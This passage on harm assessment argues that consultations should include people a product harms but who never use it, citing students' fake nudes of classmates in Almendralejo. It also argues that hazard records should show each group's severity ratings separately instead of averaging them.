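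Consulting only a product's users can also miss people the product harms. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nudes of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, as Jiao and colleagues point out, so a company that surveyed its users might not have heard from any of them. The "people affected" field should therefore be filled in early, and the consultation should start with the people named there.

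Affected people can say which outcomes count as losses and check whether the listed hazards cover what happened to them, and trained coders can then apply the definitions. But a disagreement about severity may not mean that anyone is mistaken. The *HarmPot* researchers decided to publish each annotator's ratings separately rather than push for further agreement. A hazard record could likewise show each group's ratings separately. If officials rate the severity of three months without income as 2 out of 5 and claimants rate it as 4, an average of 3 represents neither view, but a regulator who sees both ratings knows where to ask questions.
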